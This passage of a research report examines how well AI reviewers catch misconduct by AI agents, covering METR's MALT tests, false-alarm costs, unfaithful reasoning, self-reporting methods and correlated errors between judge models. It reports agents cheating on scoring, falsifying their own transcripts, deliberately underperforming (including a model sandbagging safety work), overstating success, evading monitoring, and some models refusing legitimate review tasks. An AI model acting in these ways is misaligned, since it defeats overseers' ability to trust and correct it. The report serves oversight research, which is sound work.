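On their second visit, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the agents' activity these covered. They took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and an analysis agent traced three of them to their authors. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six, so the analysis agent had missed half of those it could have traced. Its result still led the researchers to conclude correctly that most of the activity was missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts.

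Even a specific search could miss cases. An early search for deception overlooked agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts. After the researchers came across some examples, they added a search for this behaviour alone, which found at least 96 cases. That search still missed several cases they knew about from other work, so the true number is probably higher. Without it, however, they would have greatly underestimated the problem.

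### Tests on transcripts with known answers

METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems, with reference labels. People checked 2,690 of the transcripts, and METR used only those to score reviewer models.

The collection covers two main kinds of misconduct. One is cheating on a task, for example by ignoring its rules or interfering with the scoring. METR found 103 transcripts in which agents did this without being told to. The other is deliberate underperformance, in which an agent hides its ability or sabotages its own work. METR found no severe natural examples of this, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. Another model then edited the written reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction.

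The reviewer model read each transcript in pieces, always with the first five messages for context. It rated the likelihood of the misconduct from 0 to 10 and gave a reason. The best reviewers scored a randomly chosen cheating transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 96% of the time. For deliberate underperformance, the figure was 91%.

METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation, so it also measured how much misconduct the models caught at that rate. Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using two of METR's original reviewers, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

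| Best reviewers, at a 5% false-positive rate | Cheating caught | Deliberate underperformance caught |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | 87% | 78% |
| Hall and Thompson, October 2026 | Nearly all | About 80% |

The improvement on cheating may not be due to newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the cheating in the repeated test, but GPT-5 was already METR's best reviewer in 2025. The two tests may have used different transcripts, since METR published only those from tasks that were already public. With so few natural examples of cheating, the choice of transcripts could change the score by several points.

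The reviewers sometimes missed obvious cheating. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead made the scoring program's clock run 1,000 times too slowly, and described the trick in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the weaker reviewers, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't interfered with any timers. A person who read only that explanation would have had no reason to look further.

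### Underperformance is harder to recognise

Cheating usually leaves evidence in an agent's code or commands, but deliberate underperformance can look like an honest failure. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, reviewers still caught cheating about as often but caught less underperformance. Making the reasoning vaguer, shorter or partly in other languages had little effect on how often they caught either.

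The underperformance scores may be too high, because many of the agents METR had instructed to underperform wrote openly about wanting to sabotage the task. An agent with its own reasons for underperforming might not write them down. It could make the mistakes that a weaker model would make, and METR thinks a reviewer might find no sign of this in a single transcript. A tester would have to compare the agent's results across many tasks and look for failures that are surprising given its other results.

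*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a natural case that has since come to light. Evidence from OpenAI indicates that GPT-6 Astra, one of its leading models, covertly did worse on safety research. The model was also one of Hall and Thompson's reviewers, and reviewing transcripts is safety work. A test with known answers would show whether a reviewer was missing misconduct, but a low score wouldn't show whether it was careless or holding back.

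### False alarms and refusals

A 5% false-positive rate was manageable for METR's evaluations, but it would be a heavy burden for a company with many agents. Real misconduct is uncommon. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for overstated success and evasion of monitoring in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, and found severe cases of each in about 2% of them.

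Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month and cheat in 2% of them. A model that catches 98% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless transcripts will find 1,960 of the 2,000 cases, but it will also flag 4,900 harmless transcripts. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all will take about 1,140 hours a month, or roughly seven full-time staff. Checking every transcript by hand at the same pace would take more than 100 people, so the model saves a great deal of work even though most of its flags are wrong.

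Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when it is very important to catch nearly every case of misconduct, because catching more of it produces too many false alarms. They consider the models extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An operator can do this by taking the share of records the models flag and correcting it for their known errors. Such an estimate would be of little help to a company worried about a single act of sabotage.

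Raising the threshold for a flag may not help much, because METR found that most of its reviewers gave few scores between 0 and 10. GPT-5 did better than the others.

Two of the models that Hall and Thompson wanted to test, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that they could compare the results. Such refusals are a practical problem because a record of misconduct may contain material that models are trained to avoid. If an operator's software treats a refusal as "nothing found", the most alarming transcripts could go unreviewed.

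Wijk and colleagues had a similar difficulty when OpenAI's filters against misuse for hacking initially interfered with their analysis. They say it was crucial to get access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. An outside investigator may therefore need a developer's cooperation to use its model as a reviewer, even after the developer has handed over the transcripts.

### Why good scores didn't prevent a troubled investigation

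In the tests, the reviewers had a definition of the misconduct and had to distinguish transcripts that contained it from harmless ones. But Wijk and colleagues had to discover what the agents had been doing before they could define what to look for. They did not learn until their third visit, when they already had two drafts of their report, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

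The evidence was also spread over many transcripts. A message might make sense only to someone who knew what its author had just tried, which agents had read it and what they did next. An analysis agent could understand every sentence in one agent's transcript and still misjudge that agent's part in the attack.

Long transcripts make false alarms more likely too. Suppose a model reads a harmless transcript in 20 pieces and has an independent 5% chance of flagging each piece. It has a 64% chance of flagging the transcript at least once. An investigator can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on short transcripts will apply to much longer ones.

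A score from 0 to 10 is easier to check than a written account of an incident, because it can be compared with a label. To write an account, a model has to decide which events to include, how to describe them and what caused them. The account could mislead even if every fact in it were correct, as with the harmful change to Hugging Face's code. To notice that, the researchers had to review the transcript themselves, which was the work they had delegated to the model.

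Training a model to investigate can make its findings less reliable if the training rewards the wrong thing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding a behaviour they had planted. In both cases it learned to produce alarming findings artificially or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

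The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models with nothing hidden to find. The trained Haiku then matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on their overall measure, and it rarely raised false alarms about the models with nothing hidden. These investigators could ask their subjects new questions, but a reviewer reading old transcripts can't, so the results may not carry over to an incident like the one at OpenAI. Still, the experiment shows that training can improve a model's investigations when the trainers know the right answer.

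In a real incident, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Investigators can still use a model's open-ended account as a source of leads and turn each important claim into a narrower question, such as which agent sent a message or whether it used a stolen password. Wijk and colleagues did this for parts of their report and found some of the analysis agents' mistakes. This method can't reveal an event that the analysis agents never mentioned, but the researchers also read a few random passages, which might have revealed one. They could also have repeated the searches with another developer's model, though that would help only if that model didn't make the same mistakes.

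## Whether a model's stated reasoning makes its verdicts more trustworthy

Having a reviewer model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict helps in some tests, makes no difference or hurts in others, and always takes longer. The written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to why the model reached its verdict, though a moderator can still check it against the post and the policy, as with any other argument.

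### How a reasoning reviewer works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes in October 2025. Given a policy and a piece of content, the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language and then gives a verdict. For example, a video game forum might forbid promoting cheats but allow complaints about them. If a post accuses another player of using aiming software, the model might write that the post mentions a cheat, that its author is complaining, and that the exception therefore applies. The operator can read all of this and set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

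The model is a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two public versions with Safety Reasoner and with general-purpose models. In the hardest test, each model applied several policies to a text at once and got credit only if every label was right.

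| Model | Every label right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, questions to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, larger, without the safety training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

The results in the first column are better than they look. If there were ten policies and errors on each were independent, a model that labelled each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten labels right only 46.3% of the time.

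All the models in the table reason before answering, so the table can't show whether reasoning helps. The rise from 32.5% to 46.3% came from extra training. The report also gives no scores for the trained classifiers that OpenAI says can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

Reasoning takes a lot of computing because the model has to generate every word of it. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. To avoid delays, it sometimes lets a user see an answer while its Safety Reasoner model is still checking it, and steps in if the check finds a problem. By then, the user may already have read the harmful part.

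### When reasoning improves accuracy

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning in guards, which are models that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers. It trained the same model twice on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once with only the verdicts. A small Llama model had an average F1 score of 0.8135 with reasoning and 0.8142 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. T5, an older model, did much worse with reasoning (0.730) than without it (0.800). LeanGuard, a classifier about a third the size of the Llama model, scored 0.829 without reasoning and needed about a hundredth of the computing.

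Na's guard models had learned fixed categories of harm, and most of the test questions were short. Na expects reasoning to be more useful where a policy has several steps or its rules interact. Much of a platform's policy is like this, so the result doesn't establish whether reasoning helps models like gpt-oss-safeguard, which apply rules they have just been given.

Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested that situation more directly in *GMP*. They compared two models, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-v3.1, with reasoning mode on and off in two tasks. In one, the rules changed with the setting, so that a general insult was forbidden in shopping reviews but allowed in an esports chat. Reasoning brought only small and inconsistent gains. In the other, the models had to find every violation in a text, and reasoning made both perform worse. DeepSeek's macro-F1 fell from 0.57 to 0.47, and its average response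 time rose from 9.7 seconds to 70. The researchers suspect that the models overthought the rules and strayed from their literal wording.

DeepSeek was also one of three models whose votes produced the reference labels. If it voted with reasoning turned off, the test unfairly favored that mode. GLM-4.5 didn't vote and still did worse with reasoning, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Results for images are mixed. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared ResponseGuard, a guard that gives only a verdict, with a slightly larger one that reasons. ResponseGuard was marginally better at spotting harmful answers (an F1 score of 0.773 against 0.766) and about 150 times faster. It can check an answer after each sentence and cut it off partway, which a guard that reasons afresh each time is too slow to do. The reasoning guard was better at spotting harmful requests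 (0.787 against 0.759), mostly because it did better on requests that consisted of an image. The two guards were built on different models, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

Reasoning can also raise a model's overall accuracy while making it less useful to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found this when testing how well models detect harmful content and answers unsupported by their sources. With its threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless items, a safety classifier caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

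The reason is that the model became nearly certain of its mistakes. In one example, a model first gave a harmless request a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. An operator normally avoids false alarms by raising the threshold, but no threshold can separate a mistake scored at 99% from a correct verdict scored at 99%. Liu and colleagues found the same clustering of scores at Meta, as described earlier.

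In the running example of a million posts with 3,000 harmful ones, a 1% false-positive rate means 9,970 false alarms with or without reasoning. At the recall Chegini and colleagues measured, the model would catch 1,200 harmful posts without reasoning and 414 with it. Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered most of the benefits of both, but the operator still has to pay for the reasoning.

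A model can also follow a written policy without writing out its reasoning. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested models that read a policy and past decisions but return only a choice or a probability. One, Jev, was competitive with specialised or published systems on five moderation benchmarks, though it was only moderately accurate at naming the exact rule a post had broken. In several tests, its confidence scores also helped identify verdicts that people should check. A second model, Laya, was less consistent.

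Written reasoning does help with some tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports 97% accuracy with written reasoning and 6% from the question alone. Writing down intermediate results gives the model something to build on in a calculation, but recognising a threat usually doesn't require them. In the PolitiFact tests described earlier, where the models mostly lacked the facts, reasoning added little. It is more likely to be worthwhile for checking a program or following what an agent did over many steps. An operator can test this by running the model with and without reasoning on the same labelled items, at the threshold the system will use.

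### Whether the reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that determined the verdict. An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. Suppose a model clears an insulting post and cites the policy's exception for satire. The post may well be satire, but if the model would have removed the same words from an account with fewer followers, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the follower count.

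Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the explanation mentions it. For a reviewer model, the hint might be a note saying that a senior moderator has already cleared the post. If 100 verdicts changed to match the note and 30 of the explanations mentioned it, the explanations would be faithful about the note 30% of the time. Some verdicts change by chance when a model answers twice, so a careful tester also repeats the question without the hint. If 20 of the 100 changes were due to chance, and none of those explanations mentioned the note, the rate would be 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

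The best-known early experiment is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. Models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but they gave other reasons for their choice and didn't mention the pattern. *Value Leakage*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2026), describes a similar experiment in which unrelated information about values or preferences shifted models' answers to factual questions, such as rough numerical estimates.

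A hint experiment can show that an explanation omits something, but it covers only the clues that testers think to plant. Testers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing a model's reasoning with dots, or adding a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on what it had written. The paper found that, on its tasks, models often wrote a justification for an answer they had already settled on.

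Na found signs of the same thing in content moderation. When a guard model generated its reasoning again from scratch, its verdict changed for only about 5% of text inputs. That alone is weak evidence, because sound reasoning should also reach the same answer twice. In a second, more telling test, a simple program that read the model's internal state put the probability of harm at about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict, so the reasoning in between seems not to have changed the model's assessment.

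The example from Chegini and colleagues suggests the opposite, since the probability of harm rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote. Written reasoning can evidently influence a verdict in some models and merely accompany it in others, and a moderator can't tell which has happened by reading the reasoning.

### What a moderator can learn from an explanation

An unfaithful explanation can still be very useful to a moderator deciding whether to agree with a model's verdict. If it says that a post threatens a named person and quotes the threat, the moderator can find the quotation in the post, read the rule and judge whether the post breaks it, regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

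These checks are necessary because the reasoning can be wrong about the policy. OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning, so that it would remain useful for understanding the model. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can therefore contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy in the prompt. A moderator should keep the policy open in another window rather than rely on the model's summary of it. Without such checks, an AI's reasoning can mislead people, as it did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

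An explanation is much weaker evidence for an auditor, who needs to find out how the system treats posts in general. An auditor who read 500 well-argued explanations for removals could miss that the model removes posts in one dialect more often than the same posts in standard English, because each explanation would cite a real rule. Agreement between verdicts and cited rules doesn't help much either. Majumdar and colleagues found that models that disagreed about the verdict on Bluesky posts also cited different rules, but the models would do so even if they chose the rule afterwards to suit the verdict.

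The auditor can learn more by changing one detail at a time. If translating a post into a dialect or changing the author's name reverses the verdict, that detail mattered, regardless of the explanation. This test requires access to the model, which outside auditors often don't have. Explanations alone are therefore not enough to hold a platform to account. A platform can give a user reasons that justify a removal, and the user can dispute them, but those reasons don't establish that the platform treats everyone alike.

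Na suggests a cheaper method, in which a fast classifier decides and a model writes an explanation only when somebody asks for one. The explanation couldn't be the basis for the verdict, because it would be written afterwards, and a platform using this method would at least know that.

### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary explanations are unreliable, developers might train models specifically to give honest accounts of what they did. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at this by OpenAI researchers. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that report only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut therefore doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer.

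A model's confession can be only as accurate as its knowledge of itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) notes that a model can sincerely misdescribe its own actions, and that confession training covers only one kind of report. The paper proposes training the model to answer any question about its behaviour accurately, and checking its answers against what it does.

The researchers added a second role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same neural network as the assistant that talks to users, but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. In one training exercise, the researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to describe the trait from the assistant's response alone. In another, the observer had to predict what the assistant would do, and the researchers compared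 the prediction with several of the assistant's real responses.

The next tests covered kinds of misconduct the observer hadn't seen in training, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. In one transcript, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that no code had run.

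Each score below is the probability, averaged over five tests, that a method rates a randomly chosen transcript with the misconduct higher than one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to interpret the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
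| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Sharing a network with the assistant seems to help the observer, since two larger models trained on the same data but run separately scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Training the observer also made the assistant itself disclose more, and questioning it directly then gave a score of 0.892.

The observer did worse, at 0.823, when it reasoned before answering. The researchers think this is mainly because it then had to state its probability as a round number, whereas without reasoning they could read a more precise probability from the network. With reasoning, it did only as well as an outside model that read the transcript.

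This is the most promising approach so far for checking whether a reviewer model really read a long transcript, but nobody has shown that it works for that. The study used one fairly small model, its test of cheating had only 40 items, and it scored the observer's yes-or-no judgements, not its written answers. The average score of 0.907 also doesn't show how much misconduct the observer would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the assistant and observer share a network, an assistant that became deceptive might make the observer deceptive too. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

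### Being right every time

Even a faithful explanation accounts for only one verdict. An operator also needs to know whether the model would reach the same verdict tomorrow, or if the post were worded slightly differently.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and they asked each one repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

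A reviewer needs the second figure because the people the model is meant to stop can try again. Suppose a model catches a scam message 97% of the time, and its errors on different wordings are independent. A scammer who sends one version has a 3% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one version gets through rises to 11% with four versions and 46% with 20. Inconsistency also hurts honest users, since two people who post nearly the same joke may be treated differently. A high score on single tries therefore doesn't show that a model applies one standard to everyone.

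The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary posts, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also tests simple puzzles rather than moderation. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those errors than with text. A platform that reviews photographs and memes therefore has more reason for concern than one that reviews only text, and can't expect longer reasoning to solve the problem.

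An operator could build a similar test by taking a few hundred of its own labelled posts, writing three close variants of each, and running the model on all of them several times. The useful score is the share of posts for which every verdict was right.

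## Whether a second model catches the first one's mistakes

A second model usually catches some of the first one's mistakes, but fewer than its accuracy would suggest, because language models, even ones from different companies, tend to get the same items wrong. These shared mistakes, called correlated errors, also make agreement between two models weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears.

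### How often both models miss

Suppose two models each miss 20% of harmful posts. If their misses are unrelated, the second will miss 20% of the posts that got past the first, so 4% of harmful posts will get past both. If they always miss the same posts, 20% will get past both, and the second model is useless. Real pairs usually fall in between. The correlation r between their misses ranges from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones.

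To find the joint miss rate, give each harmful post a 1 if a model misses it and a 0 if not. A model's average score is its miss rate, m, and the standard deviation of its scores is √(m(1 − m)). Multiplying the two models' scores for a post gives 1 only if both missed it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is r times the two standard deviations. Therefore

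chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two models each miss 20% of mistakes and the correlation between their misses is r = 0.6, both models miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of the mistakes. That is more than three times the 4% expected if the models were independent. When both models have the same miss rate m, the second catches (1 − m)(1 − r) of the mistakes the first one misses. In this example that is 32%, compared with 80% for independent models.

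An operator who flags a post when either model classifies it as harmful gets both models' false alarms. If each model has a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Flagging a post only when both models classify it as harmful reduces false alarms but misses more harmful posts. The table shows the results of both rules for the earlier example of a million posts, 3,000 of them harmful, assuming that false alarms are as correlated as misses.

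| Rule | r | Harmful posts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | – | 2,400 | 49,850 | 4.6% |
| Flag if either objects | 0 | 2,880 | 97,208 | 2.9% |
| Flag if either objects | 0.6 | 2,592 | 68,793 | 3.6% |
| Flag if both object | 0 | 1,920 | 2,493 | 43.5% |
| Flag if both object | 0.6 | 2,208 | 30,907 | 6.7% |

When either model can flag a post, each extra harmful post caught comes with about 99 extra false alarms, however correlated the models' errors are. With more correlation, the second model adds fewer flags for the same computing cost. Correlation does far more damage when both models must object before a post is flagged. An operator who assumed the errors were independent would then expect more than two in five flags to be right, when only one in 15 would be.

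### How correlated the mistakes are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures r most directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Across the 36 pairs of models, r averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The highest value was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. If misses of harmful posts were correlated to the same degree, and each model missed 20% of those posts, about 10% would get past both models at the average r and about 14% at the highest.

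Kohli also calculated how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average r).

By this measure, the nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation of 0.39 could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on three other tasks the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. An operator would need a set of correct answers to identify the best model, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice when no such set is available.

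Some of this correlation might come from ambiguous sentences rather than shared blind spots, but the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On a task with definite answers, choosing the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found much the same result with 32 models, whose verdicts on similar sentence tasks were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. It also tested a different panel on a task closer to moderation, using 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. By another measure, based on how varied the models' errors were, that panel was worth about 2.8 independent human raters.

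Correlated models can still be worth combining. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. In a comparison of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance.

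These percentages can't go into the joint-miss formula, because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. They matter more for fact-checking, where an operator might take two identical answers as confirmation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

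*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. The answer key might be wrong on a few of those, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to the rest.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

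similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. For two models with equal error rates that give definite yes-or-no answers, this similarity equals r. CAPA also works for questions with more options and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

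Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar within the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

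This qualifies the argument that reviewers improve as models improve, but doesn't refute it. Suppose each model's miss rate falls from 20% to 10% while r rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of harmful posts that both miss still falls, from 8.8% to 6.4%, mostly because the first model is better. But the second model now catches only 36% of the first one's misses, down from 56%.

### Judges that favour their own work

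A model that rates its own work highly may be biased, or the work may be good. To tell which, a tester needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judge. One method is to look only at answers known to be wrong. If a judge accepts 60% of its own wrong answers but only 40% of another model's, a difference in correctness can't explain the gap.

Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own output above equally good work by others. Panickssery and colleagues reported it in 2024, and many evaluators responded by using a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this solved the problem. They had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without showing the judges the correct answers. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions gave an independent measure of each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge.

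The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged that a much smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that a large Llama model was right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

As Kim and colleagues explain, a judge model will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. It therefore overrates weaker models that share its mistakes and underrates better models that answer correctly where it would be wrong. This can happen without any favouritism, so hiding which model wrote the answer wouldn't prevent it.

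Self-preference doesn't seem to decrease as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so. So if a reviewer runs on the same model as the agents it reviews, as in part of the METR team's investigation, the operator can't count on using a stronger model to remove the bias.

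### When the judge and the detector share a maker

Shared mistakes can also distort the tests that operators use to choose a reviewer. If a model labels the test data, its mistakes make a good reviewer look worse than it is, while a reviewer that makes exactly the same mistakes will get a perfect score.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, may have encountered a milder version of this. HateBench tests how well detectors recognise hate speech written by language models. People labelled the original texts. For the replication, the researchers generated 16,524 new texts about 34 identity groups and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label them. After removing refusals, they had 10,953 texts to test the detectors on. The table gives F1 scores for three of the detectors.

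| Detector | Original texts, human labels | New texts, GPT-5-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| TweetHate, an open-source classifier | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.819 | 0.835 |

OpenAI's detector went from just behind TweetHate to well ahead of every rival. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because the judge and the detector both use OpenAI models. But the texts changed along with the labels, and some came from newer models, so the detector may have suited the new set better. GPT-5-mini also labelled the original texts, so scoring each detector on those texts against each set of labels separately would show how much the choice of judge matters.

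The researchers checked GPT-5-mini against people on 900 of the new texts, 100 from each model that had written them. It agreed with the human label 87.6% of the time, and most of its mistakes about hate were false alarms. On the original texts, it did better on those about Christians (F1 score 0.959) than on those about Asian people (0.754). A detector with the same weakness would score higher than it should.

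A human check supported one result that looked like favouritism. GPT-5-mini found no hate speech in the texts by GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models, and the human check found none in its 300 samples from those models. Without that check, nobody could have told whether the judge was biased or the models had written no hate speech.

### What makes a better second reviewer

Researchers have tested adding a second model from another developer more than any other remedy, and it helps only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If each judge missed 20% of errors, using judges from different families would reduce the share that both miss from 12.5% to 9.4%, still more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Kohli found an even smaller difference, and each of the three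 most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

Other adjustments to the panel did less. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt or making the models' answers more random barely changed the correlation. Having the models reason in writing first raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 and made the panel less accurate. All but one of the more sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The exception was unstable, recovering more on one task but doing worse than a simple majority vote on another.

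Choosing models for their differences works better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members ranked in the top six with models ranked 15th or lower. The panels' errors became much more varied, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers needed human labels to find these combinations, and an operator would too.

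Giving the second reviewer different information is promising but less well tested. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends grounding answers in sources instead of seeking consensus, but its vote doesn't show how much that would reduce shared errors. The case for using different information is clearest when an agent has falsified its own transcript, as some did in the attack on Hugging Face. Two models that read the transcript may both believe it, but a model with access to the server's logs could notice the discrepancy.

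Even a crude check may also help if it doesn't use a language model. Suppose a reviewer model misses 20% of violations, and a program that compares transcripts with a list of forbidden commands misses 60%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. That is better than adding a second model that also misses 20% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's. Such checks can work well in mathematics, as with Lean, but few moderation decisions depend on anything a program can verify.

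People make correlated mistakes too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were. The estimate for people may be too high, because the same annotators' majority vote defined the right answer. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better, but it is encouraging that Jain and colleagues got better results by using people's verdicts where their AI fact-checker was unsure.

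Disagreement between models can help decide which items people should review. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, the panel was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. A person reviewing only the disputed items would have seen about nine in ten of the panel's mistakes, but would have had to read 68% of all items and would still have missed the unanimous mistakes. If the models had made errors independently, about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, instead of one in 11.

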